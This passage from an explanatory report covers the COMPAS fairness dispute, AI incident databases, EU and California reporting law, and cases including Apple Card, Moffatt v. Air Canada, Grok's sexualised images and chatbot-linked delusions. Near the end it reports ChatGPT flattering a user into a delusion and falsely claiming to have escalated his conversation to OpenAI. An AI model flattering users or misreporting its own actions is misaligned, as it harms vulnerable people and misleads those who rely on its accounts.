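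Northpointe and the three researchers both objected to combining medium with high scores, so Flores and colleagues recalculated the error rates with only high scores counted as a prediction of reoffending. The false positive rate fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This reduced the gap from about 20 percentage points to 9, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were now nearly three times as likely as white ones to be predicted to reoffend, up from about twice as likely. The stricter cutoff also missed more of the defendants who did reoffend, 62% of Black reoffenders and 80% of white reoffenders.

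### ProPublica's answer

In its public reply, ProPublica accepted that Black defendants as a group were more likely to be arrested again, but asked readers to consider the tool from a defendant's position. In Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be wrongly labelled a risk. Northpointe had dismissed such error rates as having "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from a sentencer's perspective and still be biased from a defendant's.

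ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the company's other criticisms. The newsroom admitted that the records of four people out of 10,985 had overlapping time periods, which didn't affect the results. It denied neglecting base rates, because it had also controlled for criminal history, age, sex and later behaviour, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

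That comparison rules out the simplest explanations, but it doesn't fully answer Northpointe's objection. Comparing people by whether they later reoffended is another way of comparing error rates, so different base rates can produce the gap here too, unless the other factors in the comparison account for all the difference in risk.

ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk rating multiplies the odds that someone will reoffend. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but its own table shows that 59% of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. The rating raised the odds more for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

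ProPublica made a similar slip in its public reply, writing that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants "were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. Those are the percentages of non-reoffenders who were rated higher risk. Among people rated higher risk, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. The original figures were correct, but a reader who relied on that sentence would have thought that predictive value was very unequal. It was similar for the two groups, the one point on which the data supported Northpointe.

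### Why the figures cannot all be equal

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how both sides could have calculated correctly. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1 − FNR) × pN of them higher risk. PPV is the share of higher-risk ratings that turn out to be correct, so for every correct one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives:

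pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels out, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any tool and any group. ProPublica's figures for Black defendants give

1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 ≈ 0.45,

and its figures for white defendants give

0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 ≈ 0.23.

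The first number in each line depends only on how many people reoffended, which the tool doesn't control. If a new tool had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups, its false positive rate would still be about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. When the base rates differ and the predictive values are equal, at least one of the two error rates has to differ between the groups, unless the tool makes no false positives.

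Northpointe was right that some gap in false positive rates was unavoidable under its standard, but the identity doesn't imply that the gap had to be so large. A different tool or cutoff could have produced a smaller one. Base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants, but the actual ratio was 1.91. The ratio was higher because COMPAS identified 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white ones, an effect partly offset by the slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants.

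Any fix for the unequal error rates makes something else worse. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping predictive value equal, would make the tool miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. A court could instead give up equal predictive value. If both groups had the overall error rates, 32% for false positives and 37% for false negatives, 67% of Black defendants labeled higher-risk would reoffend, compared with 56% of white defendants given that label. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the label differently depending on race.

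Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a parallel result for scores expressed as probabilities, without any cutoff between low and high. They considered three conditions:

- Among people given a 60% risk, about 60% in each group should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. This is called calibration.
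- People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in each group.
- People who do reoffend should have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even getting close to all three requires getting close to one of those cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a court that stopped using software would face the same problem with a judge's own estimates of risk.

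### Choosing a standard

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) concludes of ProPublica and Northpointe that "Both were right". Their calculations were right, but their conclusions were too broad. ProPublica relied on unequal error rates to claim that COMPAS was biased in general, and Northpointe relied on similar predictive values to deny it. When base rates differ, nearly every imperfect tool will fail one of these standards, so a critic needs to explain why the failed standard matters in the particular case.

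Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone rated higher risk. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about six more days on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The disparity in labels also persisted among defendants with few or no earlier offences.

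Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, such as support to avoid reoffending. A false positive might give someone a service they didn't need, but a false negative, which was more common among white defendants, would be the more serious mistake. An agency with only a hundred places on a programme might reasonably care most about predictive value. Because Broward County used the scores to help decide who stayed in jail, ProPublica had good reason to emphasise false positives, though it could not tell from its data how many people judges had detained because of a score.

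### The error that everyone copied

ProPublica's file became perhaps the most widely used dataset in algorithmic fairness research. Three years after the file's release, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a basic mistake in it. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did the work independently of the agency, found the mistake simply by plotting the dates on which the county had assessed people.

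ProPublica's reporters had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016. People assessed after 1 April 2014 could not have two full years of follow-up, so the two-year file should have excluded them. It contained 998 of them, all of whom had reoffended. ProPublica had kept people with too little follow-up if police had arrested them again, and dropped them if not.

Removing the 998 lowered the overall reoffence rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein recalculated the main figures for each group:

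| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffence rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates didn't change, because they concern only people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The false negative rates barely changed, because COMPAS had rated the extra 998 people much like the others who reoffended. ProPublica's central finding therefore held, and so did the argument from base rates, since the groups' reoffending rates still differed by about 13 percentage points.

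In the corrected data, nearly half the people COMPAS had rated higher risk were not arrested again within two years, compared with 39% in the original file. The gap in predictive value between the two groups also widened slightly, from about 4 points to 6, which slightly weakens Northpointe's claim of equal treatment by the company's own standard.

Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had strong reason to look for such a mistake, and both missed it. They questioned ProPublica's methods but started from the files it had prepared. Agreement among several analyses is less reassuring than it seems if they all inherit the same error. Anyone checking an outside finding should rebuild at least part of the dataset from the raw records, or run a simple check like Barenstein's plot of dates. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues had rebuilt the data in 2018 and may have avoided the mistake, but they were studying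 a different question and did not point it out.

### Arrests are not crimes

Even with the dates corrected, a deeper problem would remain because the file records arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people the data count as law-abiding probably did reoffend. If COMPAS rated them higher risk, they appear as false positives even though the prediction was right.

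Uneven policing could also create a difference in base rates. Suppose 50% of each of two groups commit another crime, and police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group but 60% in the other. The data will show reoffence rates of 40% and 30%, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. Northpointe's explanation for the unequal error rates would then be arithmetically correct but would rest on a difference produced by policing. No one can tell from the Broward file how much of the recorded difference arose this way, because the file leaves out crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

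Policing can distort the predictions as well as the outcomes. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives an example with two groups, each with 3% of people committing violence. Heavier policing of one group gives more of its non-violent members the risk factors that the tool looks for. As a result, more than half of the people the same tool flags in the less-policed group are violent, compared with 11% in the more heavily policed group.

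Bao and colleagues raised broader objections in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), arguing that errors and biases in such data make them a poor benchmark for comparing methods of making algorithms fair. Researchers still use the COMPAS data, partly because few other public datasets contain both individual scores and outcomes. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the objections but includes COMPAS results so that readers can compare them with earlier work. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the data to test whether tools like COMPAS predict re-arrest any better than checking whether a defendant is under 25.

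### What happened to COMPAS

The Wisconsin Supreme Court soon cited ProPublica's study in a decision limiting the use of risk assessments, according to a 2016 column, preserved in the AI Incident Database, that criticises the study's reasoning. The ruling restricted how judges could use the scores but did not ban them.

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, kept COMPAS on the market. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still describes COMPAS as a tool used in the judicial process.

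The company, equivant, has continued to dispute outside research. In January 2018, an article in *Science Advances* on the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS described the tool as using 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this "highly misleading", because most of those items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company may well be right, and treating all 137 items as inputs would be a serious flaw in any attempt to reproduce the tool. But outsiders can't check this correction as the company could check ProPublica's tables, because the formula remains secret.

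## Databases, regulators and courts: how a finding becomes official

Researchers can't make equivant reveal the COMPAS formula, but some regulators and courts can order a company to hand over records that outsiders would never see. A finding that reaches a regulator or court may lead to a fine, a payment or a product change. Many more findings are recorded in a public incident database, whose editors have no legal powers and rely on what others have published.

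### How an incident enters a database

Popchanovska and colleagues drew 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The differences between these counts are a poor guide to how many harms occur, because the collections have different definitions and ways of admitting entries.

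Anyone can submit a published source to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor decides whether it belongs to an existing incident or a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, October 2026) lists five requirements for editors to check: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. For the causal link, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

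The case of Ruth, the invented kidney patient who took ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice, would probably pass the first four. It could still count as a near miss if a pharmacist had stopped her at the till, but usually not if the chatbot had added a warning in time, because a built-in safeguard would have worked.

Ruth's difficulty is her evidence. Editors prefer to start from an official document, such as a court filing, or from independent reporting. They use a first-hand social media post as a last resort, when it is the only direct evidence and somebody can preserve or corroborate it. Ruth could get an entry without a newspaper article, but an article would improve her chances.

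The volunteer who got the same bad answer in 14 of 100 tries would not get an incident entry, because nobody acted on those answers. Editors would file the test as an "issue", their term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. They also file a study of a widespread pattern as an issue if it identifies no particular cases. Good evidence that thousands of patients get slightly worse advice may therefore not qualify as an incident, even though a single hospitalization can.

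Database editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" until a company admits the event or a court or regulator makes a formal finding, and they keep those words if the parties settle without an admission. They don't judge whether each allegation is true, so an entry alone doesn't prove that a harm occurred.

Richards and colleagues found that the database's entries came almost exclusively from English-language media reports. Most submitters had sent a single report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors of the database. One prolific submitter told the researchers informally that the search for articles on an incident stopped when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, and the researchers suspected this cluster partly reflected what a small team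 of editors had chosen to submit.

AIAAIC's volunteers also review submissions by hand. Its online form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires the sender's real name and links to "high quality, trusted" coverage, which can include research and audits as well as news. Marta, the invented journalist who tested 12 pharmacy chains, could submit her own published audit, but Ruth would need someone else to write about her first.

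The OECD relies on software to identify and label AI incidents, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service groups articles about the same event, and OpenAI models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label given to the majority of its articles. Another model writes the summary from three articles. The OECD gives two different figures for the number of entries it adds each day, about 10 and about 30. It doesn't verify the news stories, and it was still developing a way for the public to submit incidents.

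The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. If a newspaper reported Ruth's illness in March and a court ruled on it the next year, the monitor might list two incidents, so good follow-up of a single case can raise the count.

### Harms that leave no entry

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause and keep a record. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, and the database has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Biases multiply across these filters. If a dramatic chatbot failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a quieter harm has a 50% chance, about 53% of the dramatic failures (0.9⁶) and 1.6% of the quieter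 harms (0.5⁶) will be listed. The dramatic failure is only 1.8 times as likely to pass any one filter, but about 34 times as likely to be listed.

Harms that build up slowly are especially likely to go unrecorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three databases, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. It also found that every account in the data came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child.

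According to the AI Incident Database's history, the people compiling one early batch of entries searched Google for key words, opened promising links from the first three pages of results and left out those they judged hypothetical, academic or harmless. A harm's absence from these databases is therefore very weak evidence that the harm is rare, including when a company cites that absence in its defence.

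The entries are more useful for studying what happens after a harm becomes public. Richards and colleagues expected clearly identifiable companies to be easier to hold to account, but found no sign that they were. The same organisation had built and operated the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Neither the builder nor the user was known in 9% of all incidents, compared with 29% of those with a tagged response.

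The label "response" is misleading, however. The researchers read the reports that editors had tagged this way and found that 97% were not official statements from the responsible company. Many recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done. Four fifths of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes, such as fake nude pictures of pupils at a New Jersey high school in 2023. Police there never recovered an image, but the parents, who had no company to complain to, took their campaign from the school to the town council and then to lawmakers.

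### What the law offers someone with no institution

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. Under the article, reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*, authorities must take complaints into account in that work, but complainants have no right to a decision. The Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, with important exceptions.

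The complainant first has to find the right authority. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI inside very large platforms and search engines. Other complaints go to national authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. If Ruth lived in the EU and her pharmacy had built its chatbot on another company's model, her complaint would go to a national authority. A complaint about ChatGPT itself would go to the AI Office.

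The AI Office takes complaints through an online form in any official EU language. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that complainants need no professional link to the company, so patients and campaign groups can use the form. They must give their names. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, the anonymous channel is only for people who work with AI providers or deployers. The office gives each complainant a reference number and tells them if the matter is outside its remit. It can refer the complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

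Ruth would also have to identify a rule the pharmacy broke. Dangerous advice does not automatically breach the AI Act, and the most demanding rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in certain medical devices. Amendments adopted in July 2026 delayed those rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as sensitive and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Article 113*.

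The European Commission's *Article 73* text requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The authority has seven days to act.

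Article 73's duty to report incidents could help outsiders indirectly. The deadline depends on when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a dated report from a user could be evidence that it knew. But the article gives the outsider no right to see what the company files. For AI in medical devices, companies report injuries under medical-device law instead, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The duty also has little practical effect until the rules defining high-risk systems apply. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on the duty by 2 August 2025. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft nearly eight weeks later.

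The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers access to internal data from very large platforms and search engines. Article 40 restricts this access to "vetted researchers", who must belong to a university, an institute or another body whose main purpose is research and which works without profit or in the public interest. Tom, the invented independent researcher, could not apply alone. A campaign group might qualify if research were its main purpose. Researchers at other nonprofits can still request data that anyone can already see on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to such data.

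California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, as well as from developers, about "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. These include a death or injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thousand patients hospitalized after separate conversations would not meet that definition. The state also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so a person who sends one may never learn whether others had seen the same thing.

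### Apple Card: a regulator finds no discrimination

On 7 November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, Apple's credit card with Goldman Sachs. His credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, replied that he and his wife had had a similar experience. Within days New York's Department of Financial Services announced an investigation.

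The posts were good evidence that the couple had received very different limits, but they could not show that sex was the reason, because spouses can share income and still have different debts and credit histories. Wozniak's case added little, since people with the same complaint were the most likely to reply. Goldman Sachs denied considering sex and pointed out that it assessed each applicant separately.

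The department could test this with data that customers didn't have. It obtained the bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, reviewed internal records and interviewed people who had complained. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or an unintended effect of the model. Men and women with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results. The bank could give reasons for its decisions about the people who had complained, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. The department did criticise poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which the companies had begun to fix.

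This is strong evidence against the claim that the card's model treated otherwise similar men and women differently, but it leaves other questions about fairness open. Suppose a lender gives $10,000 to applicants with a long credit history in their own name and $2,000 to everyone else. If 70% of men and 50% of women have such a history, men will receive $7,600 on average and women $6,000. An analyst who compares men and women with the same history will find no gap. Whether the lender should rely so heavily on that history depends on the law and the alternatives, and the answer matters most to women whose household accounts were in a husband's name.

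Liz O'Sullivan, who ran a company that audited algorithms, argued in TechCrunch that anti-discrimination law had fallen behind research on measuring fairness. Measurement is difficult partly because American lenders are generally barred from asking card applicants for their sex. Analysts have to infer it, for example from first names, and their mistakes make any difference look smaller. If equal numbers of men and women apply and an analyst misclassifies 5% of each, the measured gap will be a tenth smaller than the real one. That would not hide a twentyfold difference across the whole customer base, but it could matter if the difference were small.

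The department also published its conclusions without the applicants' data. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the data, but it meant that outsiders could not check the analysis the way Barenstein checked ProPublica's file, where he found a mistake in the dates. Readers now had to trust the regulator instead of the bank, which was an improvement because the regulator had less reason to slant the result.

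Hansson's wife got a higher limit soon after the posts spread, before the report came out. Hansson complained that this did nothing for customers without a large following.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a customer wins with a screenshot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied within the deadline, but Air Canada refused the discount. Its policy excluded trips already taken. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to the page containing that policy.

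Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but Air Canada still refused the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small disputes.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was accurate and another was not. On 14 February 2024 it found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

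Moffatt's screenshot was enough evidence because Air Canada, which could have checked its own records, had already admitted the error. Moffatt also didn't have to show how often the chatbot gave this answer or whether it would do so again, which outsiders often struggle to prove. The tribunal only had to find it more likely than not that the chatbot gave one wrong answer, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a measurable loss.

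Moffatt's loss was the difference between two fares. Ruth would find a similar claim harder to prove, because the pharmacy could dispute whether ibuprofen had put her in hospital. Cause is even harder to prove for families who sue over chatbot-linked delusions.

The decision attracted worldwide attention, but it doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not examine Air Canada's chatbot for other mistakes. Another customer who received the same answer would have had to bring a separate claim.

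### Grok: counting images while regulators prepare

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, and some showed children. The victims could prove individual cases, and because the pictures were public, outsiders could also estimate how many there were.

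Several did so within weeks, including AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris; Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes; the New York Times; and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had unsuccessfully sued in California.

| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Of 20,000 images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
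| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | About 6,700 sexualised or undressing images an hour |
| New York Times | Nine days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, out of 4.6 million |

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images, found that about 65% were sexualised and applied that share to the total. With a sample this large, the margin of sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000, was less precise because it was based on roughly 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

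Definitions and labelling affected the counts more than chance did. CCDH counted men, women and children and included people in swimwear, while the Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious minimum. CCDH used an AI tool to sort the pictures, and if the tool had wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, the total would be about 80,000 too high. CCDH did not examine users' requests, so it could not say how many images showed real people who had not consented. The main finding still holds, because the errors would have to be enormous to bring three million down to a level that anyone would call rare.

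xAI sent reporters its automatic message, and Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. The counters' claim was broader because it covered sexualised images, which can include a picture of a child in a bikini. X restricted image generation on the platform to paying users on 9 January and, a few days later, announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance, and the safeguards were unreliable at either rate.

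Governments acted at different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok around 10 January. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general demanded on 16 January that xAI stop producing the material. The European Commission, which had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Blocking a service is quick and needs little proof, but it cuts off lawful users. An investigation can lead to a large fine and a binding order, but it takes much longer. The Commission opened its first such case against X in December 2023 and took two years to issue the €120 million fine.

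The EU also amended the AI Act itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems with another purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers cited the widespread use of such systems as a reason for acting, but did not name Grok. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

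The wording makes outside testing useful, because testers can show that an outcome is reproducible by recording their requests and counting the results, and providers must correct misuse that others report to them. But the ban on intimate images covers only realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity. Many of the bikini pictures in CCDH's three million would fall outside it, however distressing they were to the people in them, though other laws may apply. The total would therefore overstate the number of violations of the new ban. Testing for child abuse material also remains legally dangerous, because lawmakers left the question of when a tester has a defence to national law.

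### What official powers can and cannot settle

New York's financial regulator could demand every application, while Hansson had only two. The Commission could stop X from discarding documents even before the Commission had decided what to look for. A court can question witnesses under oath and order one side to show its records to the other. These powers help most with the claims outsiders find hardest to prove, such as how common a harm is and why it happens. An outsider with only signs of a harm can make a reasonable case for an investigation by explaining which records would confirm or refute it.

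Officials answer legal questions, however, and these are often narrower than the question the public is asking. New York's finding concerned unlawful discrimination involving one card in one state. A company can truthfully say that a regulator cleared it and leave readers thinking the regulator examined everything. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay more than $89 million over the same card, for mishandling disputed charges and misleading customers about interest-free payments. Neither issue had been part of the sex discrimination complaint.

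Official findings are also slow. New York took 16 months to report on the Apple Card. Moffatt waited 15 months for C$812.02, although the dispute involved an admitted error and only a few pages of evidence. A company may replace a chatbot's model several times in such a period. An official finding can still lead to compensation for a victim or establish who is responsible, but it often can't show whether today's users are safe.

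Many disputes end in a settlement before anyone makes a finding. Air Canada had offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon. If Moffatt had accepted it, the airline would have closed the complaint for less money, and no tribunal would have considered whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Editors at the AI Incident Database would probably have had nothing to record.

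## Reports of chatbot-linked delusions: from Reddit threads to clinical research

Accounts of chatbots reinforcing people's delusions spread on Reddit in the spring of 2025 and reached a psychiatric journal and the courts before the end of the year. A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it. In the typical account, a person talked to a chatbot for weeks and became convinced that it was conscious or that together they had made a great discovery.

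In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a journal article whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Documented cases came later, mostly from the media, according to *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025).

### Cases gathered on Reddit

In March 2025 a man in Quebec emailed his family that he had used ChatGPT to develop an AI that was sentient and capable of love. Police found that he had apparently not eaten or slept for days, and took him to a psychiatric hospital. When he wrote to the chatbot from the ward, it answered, "I will never leave you." *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes how the man's relative Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach, looked for similar cases.

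Brisson wrote a questionnaire and sent it to people who had posted about chatbot-linked delusions, mostly on Reddit. In the first week he contacted about 25 people and got about ten replies, six of which described a death or a stay in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Those six replies were a good reason to keep looking, but the rate of such outcomes can't be estimated from them, because Brisson had contacted only people who had already posted about the problem.

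At the end of March he launched the Human Line Project, a support group that had documented more than 240 cases by November. It refers people to counsellors, lawyers and journalists, and shares data with academics. About 200 people belong to its online community. Some are themselves recovering, and others are trying to understand what happened to a partner or parent.

At least one regulator had heard of the problem just as early. In March a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son, who had a "delusional breakdown", to stop taking his medication. Her complaint is useful evidence because she made it before the main press coverage, which therefore can't have prompted it. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven complaints to the agency about chatbots causing or amplifying delusions and paranoia.

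Rolling Stone ran a story on 4 May, and the New York Times, Futurism and the Wall Street Journal followed in June and July. Reporters could interview families and read transcripts, so they could check far more than researchers could with a questionnaire. On 8 August the New York Times profiled Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he was a mathematical pioneer. One reader, a New York state man who goes by James, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He still believed in that mission when he started the article, but recognised his own experience a few paragraphs in.

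This kind of publicity helps people with real cases come forward. It also makes later reports less independent of one another, because anyone who has read about Brooks knows what such an episode is supposed to look like.

### Allan Brooks reports twice

Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. The conversation lasted about three weeks, taking up 300 hours and running to more than a million words. ChatGPT told him that he was creating a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. When he objected that he had not finished high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He warned government authorities in Canada and the United States, and nobody answered. He became less certain when he got no reply, and he then asked Google's Gemini about the claims. It eventually told him they were impossible.

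Brooks had already warned officials, mistakenly, that the world's computer systems were in danger. They ignored the warning, and the mathematics behind it was wrong. He then told OpenAI's support team, correctly, that ChatGPT had drawn him into a delusion. He wrote to the team several times, with a detailed account of the psychological harm and excerpts from the conversation.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole exchange and published an analysis in October 2025. He concluded that the company's replies were largely generic or misdirected (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). Support staff offered advice on personalisation settings and did not pass the case to the safety team. They apparently treated a report of harm as an ordinary product question, although OpenAI had the conversation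 that could have confirmed it.

Brooks had also tried to report the problem through ChatGPT itself, which told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, it said that the conversation had automatically set off an internal flag and that it had also triggered one manually, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT Driving User Into*. ChatGPT could not do either of these things. Its assurances were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether the chatbot had gained this ability, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. A less persistent user might have stopped trying to report the problem, believing that OpenAI already knew.

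Adler also found that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that sort text by type) that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks. According to him, the company had not connected them to the rest of its safety work.

In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had been "too agreeable" (Psychiatric Times, 2025). When Nolan later asked about Adler's findings, a spokesperson said that Brooks had used an earlier version and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. According to the spokesperson, ChatGPT now directed them to professional help, had stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraged breaks during long sessions. These changes address the danger to later users, but the statement did not explain why support staff had failed to escalate the case.

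### OpenAI's estimate and the lawsuits

Later in October, OpenAI published its own estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. NPR, which produced the Michigan Public article, could not verify the figure.

Small detection errors can greatly distort estimates of rare conditions. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users without such signs, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms, most of the total. It could also miss people whose messages showed few signs, and the true number would then be higher. Adler has warned that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", according to Santa Clara University. But an estimate of half a million users in possible crisis does not reflect well on OpenAI, and outsiders could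 not have produced such an estimate.

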